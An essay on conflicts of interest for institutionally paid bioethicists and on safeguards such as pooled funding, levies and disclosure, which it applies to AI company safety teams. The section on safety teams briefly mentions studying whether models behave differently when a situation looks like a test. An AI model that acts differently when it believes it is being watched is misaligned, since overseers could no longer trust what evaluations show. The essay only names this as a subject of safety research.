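# Safeguards for the independence of employed ethicists, and what they offer AI company safety teams

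## Employed ethicists, AI safety teams and what independence means

Many bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and biological research, are paid by the hospitals, universities and drug companies whose conduct they judge. The term "employed ethicist" covers anyone an institution pays, as staff or as a consultant, to judge or advise on the ethics of what it does. AI developers have a similar group in their safety teams, the staff who assess or reduce the harm a developer's models (trained AI systems) could do, including those who research ethics and policy. The models they assess are the products their company sells.

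Employed ethicists and AI company safety teams both work under a conflict of interest. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics*, a 2011 essay on professional codes, follows a 1993 article by Dennis Thompson in defining this as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. By this definition, an ethicist paid by the company she advises has a conflict of interest whether or not the money affects her advice, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether it does.

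Since the 1990s, bioethicists have proposed or tried four main structural safeguards, which are rules or arrangements that protect an adviser's judgement without relying on the adviser's character. Several funders can pay into a common pool, so that none of them chooses its own critic. Outsiders can review an institution and publish what they find. Rules can protect staff who object. An institution can also keep its ethics advice separate from the legal and risk departments, whose job is to defend the institution. Whether these safeguards would help an AI safety team depends partly on what independence is for, which bioethicists have debated for twenty-five years.

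### How ethicists came onto the payroll

In the late 1960s nobody held the job of bioethicist. The speakers at a 1968 conference about the first human heart transplant included theologians and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Hospitals later began asking philosophers to look at hard clinical cases, as the religious ethicist Laurie Zoloth recalled in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, a trade-press article published as companies were starting to do the same. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, came to require a formal method of resolving ethical issues. Some hospitals met the requirement by picking a consultant, and Jon Hendrix, who advised two hospital systems, said in the same article that some had picked one they knew would agree with them.

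Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Their members are usually volunteers, but many hold posts at the hospital or university that earns money from the research. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, the bioethicist Carl Elliott (2001) described how this affected a committee he joined at a psychiatric hospital. Drug companies wanted to test new drugs against a placebo in severely depressed or psychotic patients, in some trials for up to eight weeks, although effective drugs for these illnesses already existed. Elliott and others objected, and he cited guidelines, including the university's own, that ruled out such trials. The committee kept approving many of them. Some members ran placebo trials for industry themselves, and others worked under senior psychiatrists who did. The hospital's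 administration eventually dissolved the committee and set it up again with new members. This is Elliott's own account, and he does not give the administration's reasons.

Research outside universities often went to commercial review boards, which in 2001 charged about $1,200 to examine a research plan and generally paid their members. A company that disliked one board's decision could try another.

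By then drug and biotechnology companies were also hiring ethicists directly. Evan DeRenzo, on the staff of a hospital ethics centre in Washington, charged Janssen by the hour to sit in on meetings, review research plans and help with policy. Other ethicists sat on company advisory boards. University centres also took corporate gifts. SmithKline Beecham gave $1 million that funded a genetics programme at Stanford's centre, and Pfizer, Monsanto and seven other companies supported the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics. Elliott's explanation is probably right. Academic medical centres expect their staff to bring in money from patients or grants, and once it is clear that a field can attract sponsors, administrators short of cash will steer it towards them.

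Fewer ethicists work inside companies. Van Campen, Poplazarova and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for applying bioethics norms to a biopharmaceutical industry setting*, write from experience at firms such as Eli Lilly and GlaxoSmithKline. They describe ethicists helping to set company policy, for example on developing drugs for children, and advising on single cases, such as the design of one paediatric trial. In both roles, ethicists ask whether it is ethical to do something and, if so, how. Van Campen and colleagues hold that a drug company's healthcare and commercial missions sustain each other, with healthcare at the core, but critics of ethicists taking corporate pay doubt this.

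### Show dogs, auditors and judges

Elliott's best-known line is that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". A company can weaken criticism by pointing out that it consulted a team of ethicists, whatever they advised. The company may have ignored their honest advice, but the public seldom learns of this because only the advice is confidential. An adviser can therefore think with complete independence and still be used to improve the company's image.

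Defenders of paid consulting, including Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton business school, often compared ethics consultants to outside accountants. On this view, companies pay the accountants who audit them, but the accountants stay honest because they need a reputation for honesty. Elliott replied that an accountant who overlooks false books leaves evidence that a second accountant can find, while an ethicist leaves no such evidence. Ethicists start from different religions, theories and politics, and they may change their minds, so when one comes to agree with the company, nobody can establish whether the reason was an argument or a fee.

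In *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, the philosopher Lisa Rasmussen (2006) argued that a company can get the ethical opinion it wants without corrupting anyone. The bioethics literature contains reasonable arguments on many sides of most questions, so a company can find an ethicist who already holds the convenient view and hire her. She gives her sincere opinion and may never know why the company chose her. Rasmussen added that the field had no accreditation and no way to check an ethical recommendation afterwards, as one can check whether a medical treatment worked. She did not think companies would often buy opinions outright, because exposure would hurt them more than the opinion would help, and she expected the damage to fall mainly on the credibility of bioethicists. Limiting the adviser's fee does not prevent a company from selecting a convenient adviser, so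 someone other than the company would have to make the choice.

Elliott's remaining argument applies even when payment has no influence. A policeman who takes money to overlook a speeding offence has taken a bribe even if he then writes the ticket. Society pays judges but does not let litigants pay them, and a judge on a litigant's payroll would be unacceptable even if every ruling were sound. Some offices require that the holder have no financial interest in betraying them, and that the public can see this. The argument is strong only if an ethicist holds such an office, and his critics attacked that premise.

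There was little evidence that money had distorted ethical advice. Elliott had telling episodes, among them Eli Lilly's withdrawal of a gift to a bioethics institute whose journal had criticised the marketing of antidepressants, but he conceded that nothing showed the commercial review boards to be less competent than the volunteer ones. In a 2002 essay for the London Review of Books, he wrote that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised the industry that funded it. A year later, three members of the Pennsylvania centre, which had an unrestricted grant from Pfizer, published an article critical of drug company gifts to doctors. They concluded that even small gifts influence the recipient, but stopped short of calling for a ban. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* examines this case and finds the mild conclusion equally consistent with careful scholarship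 and a wish to keep the sponsor happy. Nobody can say which it was, perhaps not even the three members themselves. Because motives are so hard to establish, evidence of corrupted ethics advice is likely to stay thin, and its absence should not be very reassuring.

### The defence of paid advice

Two American professional societies, one for bioethics and the humanities and the other for health law and ethics, convened a task force on bioethics consultation for companies. Baruch Brody of Baylor led the ten-member group. Its report, *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002), favoured paid consultation with safeguards. The two societies did not endorse the report.

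The task force described an arrangement, which Rasmussen later took up, that addresses the show dog problem. The ethicist works in strict confidence and only prepares background analyses, which set out the ethical issues and the company's possible responses. The company then has no endorsement to advertise and gains little by seeking out a sympathetic ethicist. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* objects that a competent research assistant could compile such an analysis from the literature. A company that sincerely wants ethical advice wants to hear what it ought to do, but the conflict of interest returns once the ethicist gives a recommendation.

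Elliott attacked the task force in the London Review of Books for its membership as much as for its reasoning. Eight of its ten members had done the kind of consulting they were writing rules for, and they declined to say for which companies or for how much. Elliott's essay of the year before had listed two of them, Nancy Dubler and Arthur Caplan, as company advisers. These ties don't show that the guidelines were wrong, but they illustrate a difficulty for any profession that regulates its own pay, because the people who know the work best are also paid to do it.

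DeRenzo defended her own consulting on more philosophical grounds. She told Elliott that objectivity is a myth and that nobody engaged in an activity is indifferent to how it turns out. That is true, but it isn't enough to justify her consulting, because interests differ in size and an institution can remove some of them. For example, a rule can stop a judge from owning shares in the defendant, even though no rule can take away her political views.

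Donaldson also argued that without pay ethicists would consult much less or not at all, and that pay directs a scarce skill to where people value it. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* replies that if payment spoils the advice, a company that wants good advice has reason not to pay for it, and that senior academics, who have the most experience, also have the most time for unpaid work. The second point is optimistic, because few people would do a demanding job for a drug company for years without pay.

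Events soon challenged the comparison with accountants that Donaldson published in 2001. By the end of 2002, the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed, and Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. *What is Wrong with "Ethics for Sale"?* (2007) returned to the comparison with lawyers and accountants, taking that law into account. Elliott had said that an accountant's work is always open to later checking. Enron's books were, yet Andersen's concern for its reputation did not keep it out of trouble. Companies still went on paying their auditors after 2002. The history of auditing therefore gives no support to trusting reputation alone, but some support to the idea that an adviser can take the client's money if somebody else writes and enforces the rules.

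Rasmussen tried to write such rules for ethicists. They would be paid a standard daily rate, low enough to exert little pressure and the same at every company, so that an ethicist could leave one client and earn as much from the next. The rules would also limit how long she could work for any one company. But the same sum puts more pressure on some people than on others. An extra $1,000 a quarter means little to a famous professor but a lot to a junior one who teaches summer courses at two or three thousand dollars each to pay the mortgage.

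Zoloth asked the question that the critics found hardest, which was why a drug company's money is different when hospitals pay ethicists too. "All money comes from somewhere," she said. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* answers that some drug companies have a record of hiding data and paying doctors to sign articles written by company writers, so the public has good reason to doubt anyone who speaks for them. Hospitals and universities, it argues, have no such record. It adds that tenure lets professors criticise their own institutions, but admits that ethicists who are not professors lack this protection. The point about tenure seems much stronger. Elliott's psychiatric hospital earned money from the trials its committee reviewed, and the committee did not survive the dispute. A hospital's better reputation would not have helped its members. Zoloth thought that money was only part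 of the problem, since even an unpaid ethicist gains access to powerful people and secret knowledge.

About a decade later, the philosopher Rob MacDougall's *Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics* challenged the picture of the ethicist as judge. Some bioethicists think their field should take sides, for instance with the poor or with patients who cannot speak for themselves. If they are right, bioethicists resemble public interest lawyers, who may take money from the party they represent. A rule against industry funding would decide by regulation a question about the ethicist's role that bioethicists still dispute. MacDougall also thought that if some parties have advocates, industry should be able to have them too.

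Commenting on MacDougall's article, Jocelyn Downie distinguished between taking a side out of belief and taking it for money. MacDougall accepted that the difference matters morally but denied that a regulator could use it. Some ethicists find sponsors who already share their convictions, he wrote, and plenty of people in government and non-profit jobs take cautious positions to further their careers. Elliott replied in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists* that conflict of interest rules are meant to stop financial interests from compromising professional duties, and have never aimed at perfect impartiality. Giving them up because nobody is perfectly impartial would be like giving up showers because nobody is perfectly clean. The argument holds even if ethicists are seen as scholars rather than judges, given what the tobacco industry's money did to research on smoking.

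Elliott has the stronger argument, though MacDougall's analogy with lawyers deserves more than the mockery it got. Lawyers can be openly partial because the court knows whom each of them represents, the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge who works for neither side decides. A company's ethicist usually has nobody arguing against her and no judge to decide, and people who hear her on television may take her for a neutral expert. If she is to be partial as lawyers are, she would at least have to make that clear to the public.

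### Why disclosure is a weak remedy

In 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, found that only one of 89 bioethics organisations had a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website. Only two of 53 bioethics journals had published rules requiring authors to disclose conflicts. The one organisation with a policy, the University of Pennsylvania's centre, had more corporate sponsors than most, so having a policy evidently did not rule out taking corporate money.

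Disclosure then became more common, and its limits became easier to see. Elliott (2005), in *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?*, listed papers whose authors had declared their funding: one on recruiting homeless people for research, supported by Eli Lilly; one on stem-cell research, supported by the stem-cell company Geron; and one on placebo trials of mood-altering drugs, supported by makers of antidepressants. A reader of the last paper knows there is reason for suspicion, but not how much to correct for it or where in the paper to do so.

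The psychologist Sunita Sah has long studied what people do with such information. For *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. The chooser had to pick one of two dice lotteries. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in a pilot study preferred it. When advisers had nothing at stake, 93 per cent recommended A. Other advisers got a dice roll of their own only if the chooser took lottery B, and most of these recommended B. Some of the advisers with a stake in B had to declare it in writing on the advice form, and the rest had instructions not to mention it.

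| Advisers who gained if the chooser took lottery B | Interest kept quiet | Interest disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who recommended B | 77% | 88% |
| Choosers who took B | 42% | 76% |
| Choosers who took B after advice to do so | 53% | 81% |

Chance could explain the difference between the two groups of advisers, but not the difference between the choosers. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but followed it more. They reported wanting to help the adviser and feeling uncomfortable turning down the recommendation. Sah and her co-authors call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure acts on the chooser like a beggar's request. The effect was weaker when the information came from a third party, and when the chooser could decide in private or change their mind later.

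The participants were strangers choosing between chocolate bars and gift cards face to face, and the result applies only partly to ethics advice. Someone reading a journal article at home is under no pressure to please its author, and executives who listen to their own ethicist already know who pays her. Readers do face a simpler problem, which Sah described at a workshop covered in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Even when a disclosure is clearly worded, people ignore it or discount the advice erratically, because they don't know how the money has biased it.

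Disclosure also affects the advisers who make it. Sah said that advisers who have declared a conflict tend to feel they have met their moral obligation, and are then less inclined to look for a better remedy. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their setting, which reduces bias in their advice if they understand the norm to be putting clients first, but increases it if they understand the norm to be self-interest. A disclosure rule therefore does the most good in a profession that already has sound norms.

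Sah thinks the strongest argument for disclosure is that it leads some people to refuse the money so that they can report having no conflict of interest. A consultant can do this, but an employee would have to resign.

### What safety teams do, and how they differ

Nearly all members of AI safety teams are employees. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. They train models to refuse harmful requests, build systems that watch for misuse, and study whether a model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. They also draft much of the safety documentation a developer publishes with a new model. Their colleagues in ethics and policy research examine how models affect work, politics or the people who use them. These employees face the same kind of conflict of interest as those at a drug company, because a finding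 that a model is unsafe may delay a product their employer wants to sell.

The bioethics debate applies imperfectly to AI safety researchers, because it was mostly about academics who consult for companies on the side. *What is Wrong with "Ethics for Sale"?* concentrates on these consultants and sets full-time company bioethicists aside as a small minority. If a consultant falls out with a company, she still has a university salary, perhaps tenure, and a profession to go back to. A safety researcher in the same position loses her whole income, and her next job may well be at a competitor with the same incentives.

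Unlike an ethicist who advises on a drug trial, safety teams also help to build what they assess. The training that stops a model from giving dangerous answers helps make it fit to sell, and the company may ask the people who did the training whether it worked. The nearest parallel in medicine is Elliott's committee, whose members judged trials like those they ran themselves. The arrangement at AI developers does have an advantage, since people who have built a system often know best where it fails. Taking them off the work to make them independent could leave them knowing less about the system they assess.

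The form of pay can also affect independence. DeRenzo charged by the hour, and Rasmussen's low daily rate rests on the assumption that the fee is the only reward. AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares. A safety researcher who holds them gains when the company does well and loses something when her warning delays a release. She faces this pressure even if no manager is displeased, and it can continue after she leaves the job.

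Safety teams also work under greater secrecy than ethics consultants. Consultants sign confidentiality agreements, but outsiders can still argue about the moral questions they work on, such as whether placebo trials are acceptable. Much of a safety team's evidence concerns unreleased models and private training methods. But some of that evidence is of a kind that bioethics never had. When a team reports how often a model completes a hacking task, another team can repeat the test, provided the company gives it access to the model. Elliott's argument that nobody can audit an ethicist therefore applies less well to a safety team's measurements than to its judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

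Finally, safety work has no licence and no professional body that could discipline or defend its members. Bioethics had no accreditation either when Rasmussen wrote in 2006, and the societies that convened the task force declined to endorse its conclusions. But many bioethicists are also doctors, nurses or lawyers, with a licence and duties that come from outside the institution. When a manager asks a machine learning engineer for a milder report, the engineer has no such licence or duties to cite.

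### Four questions for judging a safeguard

1. Which lever over the adviser does the safeguard remove? An institution can cut an adviser's pay, end the job, close off access to people and information, or block publication. Most safeguards deal with one of these. Money from a common pool, for example, makes a critic's income secure and does not get her into the building.

2. Who can withdraw it? The administration of Elliott's hospital could dissolve a troublesome committee and appoint another. A protection that a company grants by its own policy lasts as long as the policy does, while one that rests on a statute or a contract with an outsider is harder to take back.

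3. Did it hold when it cost the institution something? A safeguard may look excellent for years because nobody has needed it. The informative cases are those in which an adviser's finding threatened a grant, a product or a reputation, and the institution had the means to retaliate.

4. Does the condition that made it work in medicine exist in AI companies? Tenure protects a professor because a university grants it, and a research ethics committee has power because the research may not start without its approval. Where an AI developer has no counterpart to the condition, copying the safeguard may reproduce its form and little else, unless a legislature or a group of companies first creates what is missing.

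## Pooled and levied funding in medicine and bioethics

In 2000 the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, published a special issue called "Prozac, Alienation, and the Self". Some contributors worried that doctors were prescribing antidepressants too freely, especially to people who were not clinically depressed. Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, had been giving $25,000 a year to the Hastings Center, the research institute that publishes the journal. Elliott, who helped put the issue together, wrote that this was the centre's largest annual corporate donation. Shortly after the issue appeared, Lilly stopped donating and cited the issue as its reason.

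Lilly objected most to an article by David Healy, a psychiatrist and historian at the University of Wales. Other contributors had accepted that Prozac was very effective and argued about who should take it. In *Universities at Risk*, Healy (2012) recalled arguing that it was not particularly effective, and that its reputation owed much to negative trials going unpublished and data on its hazards being concealed. He quotes Lilly's stated reason, which was that the centre had published "biased and scientifically unfounded" information.

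Lilly was within its rights, since a past gift did not oblige it to give again. The editors had published the issue without regard to the company's reaction, and Elliott reports that bioethicists drew opposite lessons from the episode. Some took it as proof that scholars can always turn the money down. Others thought that editors who repeatedly have to choose between scholarship and a sponsor will eventually choose the sponsor. The second group was probably right, because the known cases make editors look more independent than they are. When an editor quietly rejects a critical article to keep a donor, the donor sends no angry letter and nobody hears about it.

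Healy had interests of his own. His article did not mention that he had testified against Lilly in lawsuits brought by the families of patients who killed themselves or others. The psychologist James Coyne, in *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005), printed a message from the journal's editor, who agreed that readers should have known and said the case had prompted the journal's first official conflict-of-interest policy. Funding from another source would have removed Lilly's hold over the Hastings Center, but it would not have changed what the center's contributors earned elsewhere.

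### How a funding pool works

Suppose a funding pool had paid for the Prozac issue. Lilly and other drug companies would have paid into a single account. A body that none of them controlled would have held the money and invited applications, and a panel without ties to the companies would have scored the applications and chosen among them. The Hastings Center would have contracted with the pool. Ideally, the center would not have known which companies had paid in, and Lilly would not have known that its money was going to the center until the issue came out.

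If Lilly had paid into a pool, it might have been just as angry, but it could not have cut off the centre. It could at most have stopped paying the following year, and every recipient would have shared the loss. If the law had required it to pay, Lilly would have had to persuade the pool's managers, or the politicians above them, to change what the pool supported.

The arrangement fails if the payers can choose the questions. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reviews evidence that studies paid for by drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies tend to favour the sponsor's product, even after allowing for other biases in their methods. This may be partly because of how researchers frame the question, how they carry out the study and whether they report all of it. A pool with scrupulous referees may still produce research that suits its donors if they sit on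 the committee that picks the topics.

It is difficult to keep researchers from knowing who funds them. At the National Academies workshop on research sponsors, Sah suggested that institutions could accept money from interested companies if researchers had no part in decisions about the source and did not know its identity. She wanted institutions to adopt such a policy before any offer arrived. But if one of three donors to a pool supplies most of the money, researchers will soon work out whom they need to please.

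### Voluntary pools

Sah described a hospital that had set up a central fund of this kind. Companies contributed, and the hospital's doctors applied for grants. But once a doctor had received the money, the hospital revealed where it came from, and the doctor had to write the donor a thank-you note. This restored the personal obligation that a pool is supposed to remove, and the doctor knew whom to keep happy before the next application.

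Lisa Bero, who studies industry influence on research, had been at two institutions that tried to pool company money, and both times the companies withdrew. The workshop's explanation, a presumption about their motives, was that they would get no recognition and could no longer have influence. These are anecdotes about medical research at unnamed institutions, but they suggest why a voluntary pool is difficult to sustain. Both institutions lost their donors, and the hospital, which offered its donors gratitude, damaged the independence of the research.

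Sah proposed a different reward, in which companies could publish the total they give to independent research and take credit for it. The total would not connect a company to any recipient, so it would put less pressure on researchers than a thank-you note does. The company could also advertise the total. Elliott's complaint that companies show off their ethics consultants would apply to a large donation too, particularly if nobody at the company reads the research it pays for.

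Some reformers have wanted to pool company money inside a professional body. Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, describes a proposal for medical associations that a group of prominent physicians published in the Journal of the American Medical Association. These associations represent specialties such as cardiology, run courses for doctors and write treatment guidelines. Companies would give research money to an association's central repository or committee, and no company could choose a project or have its name attached to one. The difficulty is that the association holding the money would also hope for more of it. The physicians presumably saw this, because they also wanted associations to work towards accepting only journal advertising income and exhibition fees from drug and device companies.

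### The Health Effects Institute

A voluntary pool is more robust when its funders have opposing interests. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. Its *HEI Sponsors* page describes its income as "balanced funding" from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust fumes, and the world's motor vehicle industry, which bears much of the cost of regulation. Other public and private bodies pay for special projects. One committee of outside scientists oversees the research and another reviews the results.

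If a rule were based on weak evidence, the regulator could lose in court and the manufacturers could face needless expense, so each has a reason to want research that the other will accept. A manufacturer that stopped paying because of an unwelcome result would also lose its best way to show that a later favourable result was sound.

The institute faced a serious test in the late 1990s. Two large American studies, one by Harvard researchers and one using American Cancer Society data, had linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and the EPA relied on them when it tightened its standards in 1997. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the raw data. Harvard turned to the institute, which appointed a team under the statistician Daniel Krewski to reanalyse both studies. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results. This went against the vehicle makers' interests,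 but the industry kept funding the institute. The Health Effects Institute's annual report, *Expanding Our Vision for a Healthier Environment* (2025), describes its science as independent and impartial, but the reanalysis is much better evidence, since any such institute would describe itself that way.

Some disputes lack two well-funded sides. For example, no one with the EPA's resources was paying for criticism of how companies marketed Prozac. The institute also works on measurable questions, such as how death rates change with particle concentration, so each side can hope that better measurement will prove it right. A company that disliked an ethical argument against one of its products would have less reason to pay the institute for a second opinion.

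### The genome project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, paid for ethics work on a large scale. In 1988 James Watson, who was taking charge of the part run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that some of its money would go to studying the project's social consequences. The resulting programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) began in 1990. The NIH first reserved about 3 per cent of its genome budget for ELSI and later 5 per cent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other American agency behind the project, set aside about 3 per cent. Scholars in ethics, law and the social sciences applied for grants to study matters such as genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers, and other scholars reviewed the applications.

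The government was ELSI's only funder, so ELSI was not strictly a pool, but it solved the problem that Lilly's gift had exposed. A geneticist who disliked an article on genetic privacy had no funding to withhold, and after 1993 the head of the genome institute could not abolish the ethics budget in a bad year.

Critics objected that the programme depended on the project it studied. The ethics money was a share of the genome budget, and the agencies that ran the genome project also ran the grants. A scholar could criticise a particular use of genetic tests without risk to her income, but persuading Congress to cut the project would also have cut funding for everyone in her field. The rule gave ethicists as a group an interest in a large genome project, and few of them had much reason to ask whether it should go ahead at all. Critics also complained that the programme lacked influence, because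 its grants produced books and articles but gave scholars no say in policy. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives called for a review of genetic policy independent of the project.

The criticism is fair, but the dependence was milder than the Hastings Center's. Lilly could punish the Center for a single issue of its journal, whereas a single critical article under ELSI had no noticeable effect on the genome budget, so its author had little to fear.

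### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Marion Nestle, who studies the food industry at New York University, argues that companies' payments into a pool must be compulsory. If they are voluntary, she told Pacific Standard for *The Difficult Proposition of Getting Corporations Out of University Science*, researchers will try to please the sponsors to keep donations coming. The only solution she could think of was a levy that companies must pay by law, with an independent agency managing the money.

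Italy has had a similar scheme for about twenty years. Every drug company operating there must pay 5 per cent of its annual promotional spending into a national fund, whatever it thinks of the research the fund supports. The Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), which regulates drugs, uses part of the fund to pay for trials that companies have little commercial reason to run. According to AIFA's *Independent clinical research* page, these include comparisons between existing medicines, safety studies and work on rare diseases.

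Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, followed up the 64 rare-disease projects that the agency approved between 2005 and 2007, at a cost of €13.7 million. Of these, 62 went ahead, and by November 2015 their researchers had published results from 39 (63 per cent). The median time from signing the contract to publication was 74 months, just over six years. Allowing for the shorter follow-up of later projects, Traversa and colleagues estimated a 77 per cent chance of publication within nine years.

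This is a respectable record. In a study of 894 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved, 59 per cent led to a full publication after a median of nearly twelve years. The Italian contracts may have helped by committing researchers to publish. The agency also paid in stages, as projects reached agreed milestones, and a hospital that abandoned a trial had to return the money it had not yet allocated.

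The maker of a profitable drug would hardly have wanted some of the trials. One compared two forms of factor VIII, a clotting protein given to people with haemophilia, some of whom develop antibodies that stop it from working. Among 251 previously untreated patients, those who received the genetically engineered form developed the antibodies at almost twice the rate of those who received the form extracted from blood plasma. The plasma-derived form also cost at least 30 per cent less, and Traversa and colleagues estimated that using it could save the Italian health service more in a year than all 62 projects had cost. Six of the 39 published articles concluded that a treatment already in use did not work.

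The follow-up counted publications and had no matched group of company trials for comparison. It also judged the importance of the findings partly from the articles' own conclusions. It is therefore good evidence that a levy can pay for useful trials, but only indirect evidence that the trials were less biased than industry's would have been.

Compulsory payment did not keep the programme going, because the state could still stop spending the money on research. The agency dropped the rare-disease calls after 2007. It held three more general calls, in 2008, 2010 and 2012, but did not complete the last until March 2016, and it had put the whole programme on hold by the time the follow-up appeared. Traversa and colleagues mention scepticism about the role and quality of independent research, and suspect that officials lost patience when no results came quickly. The median time to publication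 was six years, so quick results were unlikely.

The programme has since restarted, though irregularly. The rules for its latest levy-funded call, which AIFA (2025) published in September 2025, mention earlier calls for 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2023. The new call offered €20 million for trials on drug-resistant infections and precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and other individual traits. AIFA (2025) reported that researchers had submitted 107 proposals by the November deadline, and the agency was still checking them in June 2026. AIFA has also resumed funding rare-disease research. In June 2026, AIFA (2026) announced grants of about €17.6 million for 19 projects, chosen from 100 proposals. But it attributed this money to a 2021 law on rare diseases, so the grants are weak evidence of how well the levy is working.

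The Italian rules strictly limit researchers' ties to companies. The lead investigator on a levy-funded trial may not hold the patent on the drug or have any financial interest in its manufacturer, and neither the institution applying for funding nor any participating hospital may own the licence to sell the drug. Companies can still help pay for the trial drugs. A commission scores each proposal, and the agency's board approves the final ranking.

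The commission's independence from the agency is less clear. AIFA's *Commissione di valutazione* (2025) lists the 19 people who judged the rare-disease proposals, 12 of whom worked for the agency. Two members read each proposal without knowing whose it was, and the full commission then met to agree on a ranking. These are sensible precautions against favouritism towards an applicant, but they would be less use to a researcher who wanted to show that the agency had been wrong to approve a drug. She would be applying for money to the body she meant to criticise, and would then need its permission to run the trial. Nestle's independent agency would therefore also have to be independent of the drug regulator.

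### Why ethics is harder to pool than medical research

Apart from ELSI, all of these schemes paid for medical research, so they offer limited evidence about paying ethicists. The Italian commission scores each proposal from 1 to 9 on five criteria, including methods and feasibility. Its members may disagree, but they can check whether a trial has enough patients to answer its question. Reviewers of an ethics proposal have no comparable check on its central argument, which gives the selecting panel much more discretion. A company that could not influence the author might still get what it wanted if its sympathisers dominated the panel. Payment by milestones would also be awkward, because a funder can count the patients in a trial but has no similar way to verify an ethicist's progress towards a conclusion.

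Pools also pay for projects that outsiders propose and later publish. This funding suits an institute such as the Hastings Center much better than an ethicist employed by a hospital or drug company, who needs a salary every year. A grant could in principle pay that salary, but none of the schemes above tried to secure the ethicist's access to the employer's meetings and documents.

### The sequestration thesis

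The philosopher Arthur Schafer (2004), in *Biomedical conflicts of interest*, wanted to go further than any funding pool. He argued for eliminating corporate sponsorship of university research outright, a position he called the sequestration thesis, rather than accepting the money and regulating the risks that come with it.

Schafer built his case on two scandals in Toronto. Nancy Olivieri was testing a blood-disorder drug for its manufacturer, Apotex, when she became worried about the drug's side effects and went public, against the terms of her contract. Apotex threatened to sue her, and her hospital tried to dismiss her. Elliott adds that Apotex later promised the University of Toronto $20 million, then threatened to withdraw it unless the university's president lobbied the Canadian government on drug patents. The president did so, and apologised when the story broke.

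In the other scandal, a psychiatric centre in Toronto withdrew a job offer to Healy in late 2000 after he gave a lecture that touched on Prozac and suicide. The centre had received $1.5 million from Lilly, and the programme he was to direct drew 52 per cent of its funding from companies. The centre denied that Lilly had any part in the decision. Elliott thought that the truth was impossible to know and that a company does not need to threaten anyone when a medical centre relies so heavily on its money. If he is right, rules against improper pressure will miss much of the problem, because there may be no act of pressure to forbid.

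Schafer also reviewed the evidence that company sponsorship biases drug trials. Krimsky cites a study that found a similar pattern in research on nicotine and mental performance. Scientists who acknowledged tobacco money typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved performance, while the others were more evenly split.

A voluntary pool would not satisfy Schafer's thesis, because companies would still be sponsors and could leave. A compulsory levy arguably would, because companies would pay it like a tax and have no more say over the research than other taxpayers do. A well-run levy may therefore differ little in practice from full sequestration, as long as researchers cannot take company money separately.

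The main objection is that there would be less research. Pacific Standard reported that private companies in the United States spent about three dollars on research for every dollar the federal government spent, and warned that removing business money without replacing it would mean fewer studies. *The influence of stakeholder interests on safety outcome reporting in psychedelic research* treats sequestration as a serious remedy for bias but notes that financial interests speed up the development of treatments. The latest call under Italy's levy allows at most €1 million per trial and €20 million in total, which is very little compared with what companies spend on testing drugs.

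At the National Academies workshop, Quinn Grundy, who studies industry influence at the University of Toronto, agreed that governments lacked the political will to replace all of industry's spending, and suggested asking instead which research the public needs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers in many countries tested whether blood plasma from recovered patients could treat the disease. Governments and non-profit bodies paid for nearly all of these trials and ran many of them through existing public networks. Most of the trials found that the plasma did not help, and doctors' guidelines changed quickly despite political pressure to keep using it. The trials show that public money can settle an important question quickly, although funders spend more freely in a pandemic than they do on most other diseases.

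Opponents also fear a loss of expertise. From 1996 the New England Journal of Medicine refused reviews and editorials from anyone with a financial interest in a company that could benefit from a product they discussed. Krimsky reports that its editor relaxed the rule in 2002 because too few qualified authors remained. Reviewers could then accept up to $10,000 a year from each company. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses the causes of cancer, lets experts with a conflict of interest attend its meetings to answer questions about the studies, but they may not draft the text that interprets the cancer data or help reach the conclusions. This keeps most of the benefit of their knowledge, and it seems a better model than the journal's cash limit.

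Coyne complained that Elliott and Schafer had turned a complicated man into a martyr. Healy had taken money from many drug companies, including the maker of a rival antidepressant that he had praised in print. When he settled with the Toronto centre, he announced that drug companies had played no role in its decision. These facts weaken one of Schafer's two examples, but they weaken the thesis much less, because a rule against company sponsorship would have covered Healy's sponsors as well as Lilly.

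Krimsky himself would prohibit financial ties only where they compromise a scientist's autonomy, a university's independence or public trust in research. Others hold that conflicts of interest are so widespread that institutions should manage them rather than try to eliminate them. Krimsky's selective approach is probably as far as any government would go in drug development, where companies supply so much of the money.

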